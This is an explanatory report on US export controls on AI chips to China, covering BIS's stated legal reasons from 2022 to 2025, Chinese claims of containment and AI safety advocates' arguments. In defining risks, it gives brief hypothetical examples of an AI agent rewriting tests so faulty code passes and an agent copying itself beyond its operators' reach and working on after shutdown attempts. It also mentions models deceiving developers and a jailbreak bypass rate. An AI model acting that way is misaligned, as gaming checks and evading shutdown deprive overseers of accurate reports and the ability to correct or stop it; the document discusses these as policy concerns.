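# Why the United States restricts AI chips: official reasons, AI safety arguments and the Chinese charge of containment

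## How US chip controls work and what counts as a reason for them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies use to train and run systems such as chatbots. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, writes and enforces the restrictions. People disagree about their purpose. In its published rules, BIS gives military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance as its reasons. Western advocates of AI safety, a field concerned with the harm that advanced AI could do, defend the controls because they might allow more time for safety research or keep the number of leading developers small. Chinese officials and analysts reply that the security and safety arguments are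 a cover for containment, an attempt to limit China's development as a whole. Judging between these accounts requires some knowledge of how export controls work and where in them the government states its reasons.

### Licences and the law behind them

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular shipment. Most American goods are exported without one. Sellers of goods on a control list may have to apply for a licence, naming the product, the buyer and the intended use, and can then ship only if the government approves.

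BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act requires the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction, their onward shipment from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. It also covers some activities of Americans, such as work relating to missiles or to foreign military and intelligence services, so the government can restrict technical help as well as goods. The Commerce Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and uses that threaten US security. The Secretary can also attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

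Congress allowed export controls only as far as they are necessary for two broad ends. One is to withhold items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The other is to further US foreign policy significantly or to meet international obligations. The law also lists more specific purposes, including stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, countering terrorism, preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States and protecting human rights. Each reason that BIS gives for the chip controls clearly fits a purpose on that list.

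Congress's list of reasons covers only some of the worries of AI safety advocates. It clearly covers a terrorist using an AI system to build a weapon, but not an AI system escaping the control of its well-meaning developers. Congress wrote about weapons, military programmes and deliberate attacks, and did not mention accidents. An official who wanted to act on that second danger would probably have to cite foreign policy, which is a broad category.

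The passage of ECRA most relevant to the Chinese charge of containment is its leadership clause. Congress declared that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". It added that this leadership requires American firms to be competitive in global markets, and that officials must keep evaluating the effect of controls so that they do not damage it. In context, the clause largely limits controls that would lose American companies their customers, although its opening statement, read alone, looks like a justification for holding rivals back.

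A neighbouring provision goes further, directing the President to maintain US technological leadership and to protect American advances by prohibiting unauthorized transfers of technology, particularly where a country may pose a significant threat. The US can keep its lead by advancing faster or by slowing its rivals. ECRA plainly favours the first method but leaves room for the second. It leaves less room for controls that serve only commercial advantage, because Congress added that officials may use the authority only to further all the act's objectives, including the military and foreign policy ones.

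The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has cited leadership when easing the burden of its controls. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme that it later mostly rescinded, BIS quoted the leadership clause to explain why it was giving companies extra time to comply. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, it invoked the need for "technological superiority." Under the revision, an exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to American customers. BIS said it intended such conditions to keep the buyer country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a concern about relative national position that goes beyond any particular weapon.

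### Where a rule carries its reasons

BIS publishes its rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and each rule amends regulations that exporters must follow. The amendments are usually dense with product codes, but a preamble before them gives the government's explanation. In the preamble to its October 2022 rule, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) described how China was using advanced chips, cited an American intelligence assessment and explained why existing controls fell short. A preamble doesn't bind exporters, but it gives the fullest public account of what the agency believed it was doing, or wanted to be seen doing.

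The regulations also give each item a formal "reason for control". For AI chips shipped to China, the main reason is Regional Stability (RS), which is closer to a filing category than a diplomatic theory about East Asia. The *Regional stability* section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, places AI chips under the same heading as thermal imaging cameras and spacecraft. Exporters use the label to look up licensing requirements, but they can learn little from it about why officials chose a particular chip or country. The label still has a military basis, since for many goods under this heading officials ask whether an export could strengthen a country's forces in a way that would "alter or destabilize a region's military balance".

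Whether a sale goes ahead depends heavily on the licence review policy, the standard by which officials judge an application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant overcomes the presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without starting from refusal, and under a presumption of approval, they expect to approve it. The policy can depend on the buyer. Under the regulations as of June 2026, officials would presume approval for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, going to a facility in China if its owner was headquartered in a country outside the arms-embargoed group. They would presume denial if the facility was Chinese-owned.

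Review policy can change while the formal reason for a control stays the same. The January 2026 revision, one of the larger changes in the policy, moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter met a list of conditions. The formal reason for the controls was still Regional Stability.

A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and then brings the rule into force. BIS often issues an interim final rule instead, which takes effect before the comment period ends. The first parts of the October 2022 rule applied from October 7, while comments were open until December 12. BIS justified this by citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. BIS used the same procedure in November 2026 for a rule on remote access, which means renting chips in someone else's data centre. That rule took effect on November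 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

BIS can do this because a provision of ECRA exempts most of its work from the usual notice-and-comment requirements and from the general statute under which courts review agency actions. Most agencies draft a preamble knowing that a judge may throw out the rule if the reasons are thin or look like a pretext. BIS faces much less of that pressure, which is a good reason to read its preambles with some care. Before changing the regulations, the executive branch must still notify two congressional committees of the "intent and rationale" of the change.

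### Why chips, and which dangers

Training an AI model means adjusting its many internal settings step by step until it performs well. Each step requires a huge number of small calculations, and AI chips can do many of them at once. Running the finished model requires the same kind of calculation. The processing power used for training and running models is called compute. Over the past decade, developers have improved their models partly by using more compute, along with better data and methods.

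Of these ingredients, only compute can be stopped at customs. Methods travel in papers and in people's heads, and data moves as files, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. BIS defines the chips it controls mainly by technical performance. This approach is blunt, because the same processor can help simulate a missile or train a model to read hospital scans, and a performance threshold restricts both uses. Since a control on compute can serve several purposes at once, the control alone doesn't show which purpose its makers had in mind.

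The dangers that people hope to reduce by limiting compute differ too. AI safety writers usually separate the following:

- Misuse is harm by people who use an AI system as a tool. In its 2025 rule BIS described a model that gives non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice they need to make a chemical or biological weapon.
- Misalignment is a failure to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A programmer might ask an AI agent to fix a faulty program so that it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests.
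- Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop a system. An agent that had copied itself to computers beyond its operators' reach, and carried on working after they tried to shut it down, would be an example.

Misalignment can lead to loss of control, though a misaligned system that its operators can switch off is a nuisance or a local hazard. Misuse does not require misalignment, since the system does what a malicious user asks. Writers call any of these a catastrophic risk when it could cause harm on a very large scale. The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters for export controls because the risk of misuse depends on who holds the technology, while a misaligned model could be dangerous whoever holds it. An argument for keeping chips from a hostile army may therefore be a weak argument for keeping them from a careful foreign laboratory.

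### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents and "security" protection from enemies. Chinese has one common word for both, *anquan* (安全). National security is *guojia anquan*, and AI safety is *rengong zhineng anquan*, which can equally mean AI security.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and a translator's choice between them can suggest more agreement than exists. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as evidence that developers in both China and the United States see a need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project,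 which studies Chinese media and political language, urged caution, pointing to Chinese technical standards released in March 2025 that use the same vocabulary. The standards require developers to test models against at least 2,000 questions, and their list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity.

Colville showed convincingly that the Chinese term is broad enough to include political control. His inference that the signatories probably understood the pledge in that sense is weaker. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standards, but a company can help write censorship rules and also worry about a model going out of control. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argues with some justification that official Chinese usage has begun to include international concerns about existential risk.

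The ambiguity also affects how American arguments are read in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both security and safety. When an American official defends chip controls on grounds of national security and an American researcher defends them on grounds of AI safety, a reader in Beijing can easily hear two versions of one argument, made by people on the same side. An English reader hears two arguments from people who may never have met. A Chinese complaint that Washington abuses *anquan* may likewise be aimed at the official, the researcher or both, and only the context shows which.

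### Stated rationale and motive

A stated rationale is the reason a document or an advocate gives in public for a control, while a motive is the reason the decision-makers acted. The two can differ without anyone lying. ECRA sets out the permissible grounds, so a government lawyer will write a preamble around those grounds even if officials also discussed others. One official might have cared most about hypersonic missiles, another about China's economic rise and a third about loss of control of AI, and all of them could have approved the same text.

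It is not always clear whose reasons a rule's preamble contains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, connected this wording to a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

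The same press release contains BIS's mission statement, which includes economic objectives and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Leadership is therefore a declared goal of the agency, though wanting to lead is a weaker aim than wanting to contain China. Outside observers sometimes go further than this. Morrison Foerster's lawyers described the controls since 2022 as part of a geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. Their reading is informed, since they advise exporters, and it resembles the Chinese one, but it is not direct evidence of what officials thought.

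The reasons BIS gives for the controls differ from those AI safety advocates give, and the Chinese argument often treats this difference as a sign of concealment. But most advocates have no hand in drafting the rules, so their reasons are mainly evidence of their own views. One would expect the same difference if BIS meant exactly what it wrote and others happened to like the result, if some officials feared losing control of AI but the law gave them no category for that concern, or if the true aim was containment. Distinguishing these possibilities requires other evidence, such as what officials said when they were not drafting rules and whether the controls suit their stated purpose.

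## What the rules of 2022 to 2025 say they are for

BIS explained its chip controls at length in rules of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, and more briefly in a policy statement of May 2025. Almost all of these explanations mention China's armed forces, but the later ones discuss AI much more. In 2022 BIS was mainly worried about powerful computers that help engineers design weapons. By 2025 it was also worried about AI models that could help people with little training make weapons.

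### October 2022: supercomputers, missiles and surveillance

In its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated AI as one of several uses for fast computers. It wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers improve data analysis, "including through artificial intelligence (AI) applications". It said China's armed forces were already using such systems to plan, make decisions and manage supplies faster and more accurately, and to improve autonomous systems, including some that jam enemy signals or gather intelligence from them. It also said that weapons designers were using the computers to improve calculations for nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles, and that the authorities were using AI tools to track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

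Chips can help a country develop nuclear weapons by running simulations. Modelling a nuclear explosion or a missile's flight takes enormous amounts of data and calculation, and a faster, more efficient chip handles more of both. BIS gave the example of gate-all-around transistors, a newer chip design that it said runs 50 percent faster and naturally resists radiation, which is useful in military satellites. It also cited a 2021 American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

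That assessment is good evidence that China wanted more nuclear weapons, but little evidence that the newly restricted chips would help to build them. BIS had more direct evidence in its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In 2015 it had listed four Chinese organisations involved with supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The listing connects supercomputing in general to a specific harm, but it predates the AI chips at issue. BIS gave no source in this part of the preamble for the claims about jamming and military planning.

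BIS also justified restricting all of China, and not just its military and military laboratories, by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces. Under earlier controls, American engineers generally needed permission only if they knew that their work would contribute to a prohibited use, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that fusion makes this hard to know, because an item sold to a civilian firm may end up in a weapon. The new rule therefore required Americans to obtain a licence before helping with advanced chip production in China, even if they could not determine the final use.

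This is a reasonable argument for caution, and much of the later policy rests on it. But if any civilian buyer may pass what it buys to the army, the government can justify withholding almost any technology an army would find useful. In 2022, BIS applied the argument only to the most advanced chips and the tools for making them.

BIS's summary of its purpose is ambiguous. It said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities for uses that are contrary to" American interests. Taken literally, this means BIS objected only to harmful uses. But blocking a shipment of chips blocks the harmless uses too, so in practice the rule would slow Chinese AI in general. BIS also mentioned China's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which is a national ambition and not a weapons programme, and it described China's ability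 to make such chips at home as contrary to US security.

### October 2023: models that improve weapons

In the 2022 account, chips mainly helped designers and commanders by doing their calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that developers use chips to train advanced AI models, which then improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. BIS wrote that China wanted such models because it aimed to overtake America and its allies in military strength.

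The extra step matters because civilian AI laboratories also use their chips for training. A rule against nuclear simulation would not affect most AI companies, whereas a rule against training powerful models affects all of them. In the same rule, BIS used the phrase "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means it has both civilian and military uses. The phrase describes a product of the commercial AI industry, and the military concern is about what somebody might later do with it.

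BIS published a companion rule on chipmaking tools the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later described that rule as covering tools for making chips that could further the development of weapons of mass destruction and several emerging technologies, including advanced AI systems, autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and hypersonics. This description presents AI as a concern in itself, whereas a year earlier BIS had treated it as a way of processing data.

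In the 2023 rule, BIS also replied to public comments on the 2022 rule. It had received 43 comments covering 78 topics. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was overly broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about an unlevel playing field and intended the controls to be as focused as possible. Another commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for existing controls on electronics and computers, or at least show them to its technical advisers. BIS called this "somewhat outside the scope" of the 2022 rule but agreed to address the comment.

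A third exchange shows more clearly what BIS wanted to prevent. Commenters had asked for more time before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire tools for advanced chipmaking and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Any regulator who expects hoarding would reason this way. Still, the danger BIS describes here is that Chinese firms would become good at making chips, and it puts less emphasis on the military use of those chips.

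### December 2024: memory chips and a self-sufficient industry

The December 2024 rule extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its explanation by saying that China's leaders had sought for decades to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which BIS took to mean one controlled by the government and free of foreign suppliers. State media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. BIS presented the chip industry as a critical part of the Communist Party's effort to build a world-class military by 2049.

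BIS used this to build its legal case under ECRA's provision on foreign military potential. It argued that a self-sufficient chip industry is a critical factor in China's military goal, so the law allows the government to withhold what that industry needs. The Chinese state media reports are useful evidence because they show people in China themselves connecting chips with the armed forces. The weakness in the case is that the controlled items are far removed from the harm. An etching machine sold in 2024 helps equip a factory, but the factory's chips may not go into weapons, and those weapons may not matter to an army in 2049.

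Some of BIS's wording went beyond military concerns. It wrote that China was shaping its chip industry for its own advantage, at the expense of American and allied "technology leadership". The rule's summary described new measures to "impair the capability" of certain countries and entities to make advanced chips. In its press release on the rule, BIS said one aim was to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare. This wording gives more support than the 2022 rule to the claim that Washington means to hold back Chinese industry. However, BIS tied each of these aims to the armed forces and described the controls as calibrated to spare global commercial supply chains.

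BIS also treated China's response to the earlier controls as a reason for new ones. It cited Chinese research on chipmaking tools, new facilities that could serve as alternative suppliers and state funding for domestic toolmakers, and described all three as responses to existing restrictions. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a country that loses its foreign suppliers will naturally try to replace them. BIS partly answered this objection by saying that the ambition was decades old. Even so, its reasoning leaves China no obvious way to reduce the threat except by giving up the industry.

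BIS gave a different reason for restricting memory chips, one that concerned AI directly. It said advanced AI models and supercomputing could support military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The concern about non-experts was new to this argument. The Chinese military has experts, so this concern makes most sense as a fear about terrorists or states without a weapons programme.

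### January 2025: frontier models and malicious actors

The worldwide AI Diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last days of the Biden administration, begins by listing the same four harms. BIS cited the annual threat assessment that the US intelligence agencies published in February 2024 as its source for them. It added a finding by the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop "for both state and non-state actors".

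The rule covered model weights as well as chips. Weights are the numerical settings that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights of an advanced model and so gains permanent access to everything the model can do. Developers usually add safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon, but someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft may spread a model around the world. For these reasons BIS thought that even one diversion of the most advanced weights could pose an extreme risk. It therefore set a presumption of denial for export licences to most destinations, but made an exception for companies from a short list of partner countries if they met security conditions.

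BIS also had to justify applying a worldwide rule to friendly countries. It argued that chips could be stolen or diverted even when the buyer had passed its checks and the destination was an ally with strong export controls. It still cited Chinese buyers as well as terrorists and thieves, and pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips in places without controls.

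BIS said this rule differed from earlier ones in the quantity of chips it addressed. The earlier controls, it explained, rested on the finding that military and intelligence services could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips. The new limits on other countries dealt with the large clusters that developers need to train the most advanced models. Under this argument, a few thousand chips in Brazil, for example, would cause little concern, but a cluster large enough to train a frontier model would be a concern. The reasons BIS gave at the start of the 2022 preamble do not mention quantity, so BIS may have drawn this distinction partly in hindsight.

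Technological leadership also had a different role than in December. BIS counted American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, but treated it as a reason to let chips out, because US developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers. In two rules issued about six weeks apart, BIS used leadership to support both restrictions on a rival's industry and freedom for American companies, which suggests that the word had no fixed meaning in its reasoning.

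### May 2025: back to military intelligence

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports in an update that BIS began to rescind the Diffusion rule on May 13, 2025, under President Trump. The same day, BIS issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. According to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, BIS warned that access to these chips could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

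The guidance was not a regulation, but it could still create obligations. Some American export controls apply only when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that a product will serve a prohibited use. By announcing that AI training could lead to such uses, BIS made it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. This approach resembles the military-civil fusion argument of 2022, since both dealt with sellers who cannot see what happens to a chip after delivery.

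The narrower list of harms may reflect the new administration's priorities, but it may equally reflect the document's purpose. BIS was explaining how existing rules apply, and those rules already prohibited support for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so it had little reason to mention other harms.

### How the reasons changed

The table sets the five texts side by side.

| Text | Harms named | Actors feared | Role of AI |
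|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Better military decisions, electronic warfare, nuclear and missile design, surveillance | The Chinese state and armed forces, with civilian firms as a channel to them | One use of advanced chips and supercomputers |
| October 2023 rule | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons, surveillance | China, seeking to surpass the US and allied militaries | Trained models that improve weapons and surveillance |
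| December 2024 rule | Military modernization, weapons made easier for non-experts, cyberattacks, surveillance | China, above all its chip industry | A main reason for restricting memory chips |
| January 2025 rule | Military and intelligence uses, weapons made easier for non-experts, cyberattacks, surveillance | Malicious states and non-state actors, including terrorists | Frontier models as the thing to control |
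| May 2025 statement | Military-intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction | Users in arms-embargoed countries, including China | Model training as a step towards these uses |

In the last column, BIS's concern moves fairly steadily from computers that run AI among other programs to the training of AI models. This change probably followed the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first rule, and within a year officials could see what a large general-purpose model was able to do.

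The feared actors change less steadily. The first and fourth rows fit a gradual shift from the Chinese military to malicious actors of any kind, but the December 2024 rule is about China from its first sentence, and the May 2025 statement returns to military users in embargoed countries. Non-state actors are prominent mainly in the January 2025 rule, the only one that covered the whole world. There BIS expressly left its strict treatment of China and other arms-embargoed countries unchanged and applied the new requirements to everyone else. The rule's preamble is therefore a poor guide to why the United States stopped selling its best chips to China, even though BIS repeated there that it wanted to keep frontier models from countries of concern.

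### Safety, alignment and human control

The words "safety", "alignment", "human control" and "oversight", which AI safety advocates would look for, do not appear in the background section of the October 2022 rule, where BIS sets out its reasons. They are also absent from the introduction to the October 2023 chip rule and the background section of the December 2024 rule. Every danger described in those passages comes from someone deliberately using a computer or a model.

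The January 2025 preamble differs in using the word "safety", though it does not mention "alignment", "human control" or "oversight". It uses "safety" in several senses. BIS wrote of risks to "public safety" and of buyers who meet "security and safety standards". It also gave the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, a part in deciding which published model was the most powerful. Two other passages come closer to what advocates mean by AI safety.

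In the first, BIS said that letting the technology spread in stages would, among other benefits, allow a fuller understanding of the risks of each generation of models and "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. BIS set some of its limits on foreign clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the leading edge.

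This is an argument for delay, and anyone who wants more time for safety research could welcome it. But leading American developers could go on training at full speed, so the rule would not delay the day when a model in California deceived its developers. The delay is much more useful against misuse. If testers find that a new model will explain how to make a nerve agent, its developers have some months to improve its safeguards before copies sit in data centres where theft is more likely.

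In the second passage, BIS quotes President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. This wording could cover a faulty or biased medical program, or a model that its operators can't switch off. BIS did not say which of these it meant, and it immediately returned to the risk that advanced models or chips would reach the wrong people.

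BIS also cited safety as one of its reasons for not controlling open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It said small research groups use these models to study "model safety and trustworthiness" and to work on defences against cyberattacks and other AI risks. It judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the dangers for the time being, arguing that published models were then weaker than the best private ones. An official who mainly feared an uncontrollable model would find this decision harder to defend, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

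### Where the government did mention loss of control

The American government was more explicit in Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of internal settings and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

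The definition gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example most naturally describes a system that misleads the people in charge of it, which is a form of loss of control.

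BIS used the order's definition, including evasion of human control, in a rule it proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required American companies to report every quarter on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters, including the results of safety tests. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry for national defence, and said the government needed to know whether such models were safe and reliable. BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

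Four months before the Diffusion rule, BIS, the agency that writes the chip controls, had put loss of control into a draft regulation. The Diffusion rule shares some phrasing with the order. Both mention powerful offensive cyber operations and non-experts who build weapons of mass destruction. The order then mentions models that evade human control, while the Diffusion rule mentions human rights violations such as mass surveillance. BIS certainly consulted the order when it wrote the Diffusion rule, because it quoted the order's definition of model weights.

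The difference has at least two plausible explanations. One is legal, since ECRA mentions weapons proliferation and human rights but not software that escapes human control. The other is practical. BIS may have put each danger in the document that could address it, because withholding chips from China does not stop an American model from deceiving its developers, whereas requiring developers to report test results might help.

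BIS was willing to name the evasion of human control in public when it thought the concern relevant, but it left that concern out of the chip rules. This makes it harder to argue, as is commonly assumed, that the chip rules were a loss-of-control policy which officials could not openly describe as one. People who hold that view can offer the legal explanation for the omission, but they need evidence from outside the rules to support it.

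### The official case

When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Diffusion rule, its senior officials defended it in a press release. Matthew Borman, then acting assistant secretary for export administration, cited the "quintessential dual-use nature of artificial intelligence". Alan Estevez, then head of the agency, expected AI to grow more powerful and produce highly capable models with significant civilian and military uses. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, for the purposes the government feared.

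The case for the rules is stronger when one reads all the preambles together. A model that helps chemists find medicines can also help them find poisons, so no inspector can separate safe models from dangerous ones at the border. A civilian buyer's promise means little in a country that is deliberately removing the barriers between its companies and its army. Chips are the best place to intervene because a rival who has copied a model's design still needs thousands of advanced processors to produce good weights. The government has to act early because it cannot recall leaked weights, and buyers who expect a rule will stockpile chips.

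Officials could also argue that they had limited the burden of the rules. Under the Diffusion rule, companies from 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Small orders in most other countries were exempt from licensing. The rule placed no new restrictions on using advanced American models over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could still use them. Borman said the aim was to open paths for "trusted partners" while keeping AI out of weapons systems that threaten the United States.

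How persuasive this case is when applied to China depends mostly on military-civil fusion. If Chinese companies routinely share their technology with the army, a sale to any of them is close to a military sale, and BIS's refusal to distinguish between buyers makes sense. But it mainly harms civilians if most of these companies have little to do with the army. BIS cited Chinese policy and several listed organisations to support the view that such sharing is routine. It also acknowledged in 2022 that chipmaking tools serve health care and transport, but in setting out its reasons it did not estimate what share of the restricted technology would have gone to the military.

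## What AI safety advocates say the controls are for

BIS had to justify its rules on grounds that Congress had approved. Supporters outside the government had more freedom, and those who work on AI safety have defended the chip controls for reasons that barely appear in the rules' preambles. In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission on the website of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, researchers welcomed BIS's recent chip rule but asked for an explicit strategy behind it.

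AI safety advocates make at least four separate arguments for the controls. Writers often treat them as a single argument, though a reader could accept one and reject the others.

### A lead to spend on safety

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models and presents safety as central to its mission. In February 2025 Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him how he had come to support export controls when the AI safety community, Amodei included, had warned for years about racing. Amodei replied that the two things "aren't really opposed". His reasoning goes like this:

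1. Developers need time to make powerful AI safe, and a country that takes that time loses ground to one that does not.
2. If the US and China are level, neither will slow down. American legislators will also hesitate to pass safety laws, because opponents can answer that China would jump ahead. Amodei called that answer "absolutely correct".
3. The US can build a lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but speeding up leaves less time for care.
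4. Chip controls hold China back, so they widen the lead without using up that time.
5. The US can then spend part of its lead on safety and still be in front.

In Amodei's example, the US has a two-year lead and might use six months of it to make sure its own systems are safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

The last step of this argument is the weak one, because chip controls can create a lead but don't make anyone use it for safety. American companies race one another as well as China, and Amodei counted three to five of them at or near the frontier. He answered that one law could bind all the Western companies, whereas no authority can bind both the US and China. That is true, but until Congress passes such a law, the companies can use the lead however they like, including to release products faster.

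The lead also has to be long enough to allow a pause. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A six-month pause could have used up most of that lead. Anthropic thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the government closed the gaps in the controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

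Developers also need something useful to do with the time gained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently on their own. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### Fewer developers

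The blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* gives a short version of the case against proliferation. It argues that existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, rises with the number of people who can build powerful AI, and that export controls lower the risk by reducing that number.

The post's author accepts this reasoning but objects when American researchers conclude from it, as they often do, that people of every nationality should support the controls. People may agree that only a few actors should have powerful AI and still disagree about which ones. The author writes that the controls create "winners and losers", and a researcher in Beijing has no obvious reason to support them when China is among the losers.

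Anthropic's 2028 paper has evidence that could support the first premise. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights.

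Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in the comparison, though the 94 percent figure comes from a government body. A bigger problem is that the evidence concerns how a model behaves and whether its developer publishes the weights, while the controls restrict buyers by country. An American company that published a dangerous model would do the same damage, and the chip controls would not apply to it. Amodei made a similar point in a July 2026 letter. According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report, he wrote that open models are potentially riskier than closed ones, whether from China or elsewhere, because developers can hardly monitor them.

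It is also unclear how much the controls have reduced the number of developers. More than two years after the first rule, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had joined the American companies near the frontier. Without the controls there might have been five such Chinese companies, but nobody can check.

Even the post's author had doubts about how the US was applying the controls. The author considered the frontier models of the time well below the level at which they would be dangerous, and so saw no clear safety reason to keep Chinese companies from developing them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes that the US stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with restrictions to catch dangerous uses. In 2025 Amodei had some sympathy with this reasoning and worried less about renting than about sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at once. He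 still wanted the government to end large-scale renting eventually. BIS took the opposite approach in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Chips as a way to check an agreement

Some advocates are less interested in who is ahead than in whether everyone could agree to slow down. Researchers in compute governance, the study of processing power as a tool of public policy, start from the difficulty of checking such an agreement:

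1. A government will limit its own AI development only if it can check that its rivals keep to the same limits.
2. A rival can hide code and research fairly easily, but not the clusters of chips that train the most powerful models, which fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity.
3. Inspectors who know how many chips exist and where they are can estimate whether anyone could be training a model above the agreed limit.
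4. Applications for export licences already contain some of this information.
5. Governments could therefore build on chip controls to verify an agreement that binds every country, including the US.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, commented to BIS on the worldwide chip rule. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed how the rule related to catastrophic risk, and especially "the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development". MIRI supported the rule's general approach as good for national security and for reducing catastrophic risk. It also asked BIS to change the compute allocations and pay more attention to the security of model weights and to algorithmic progress.

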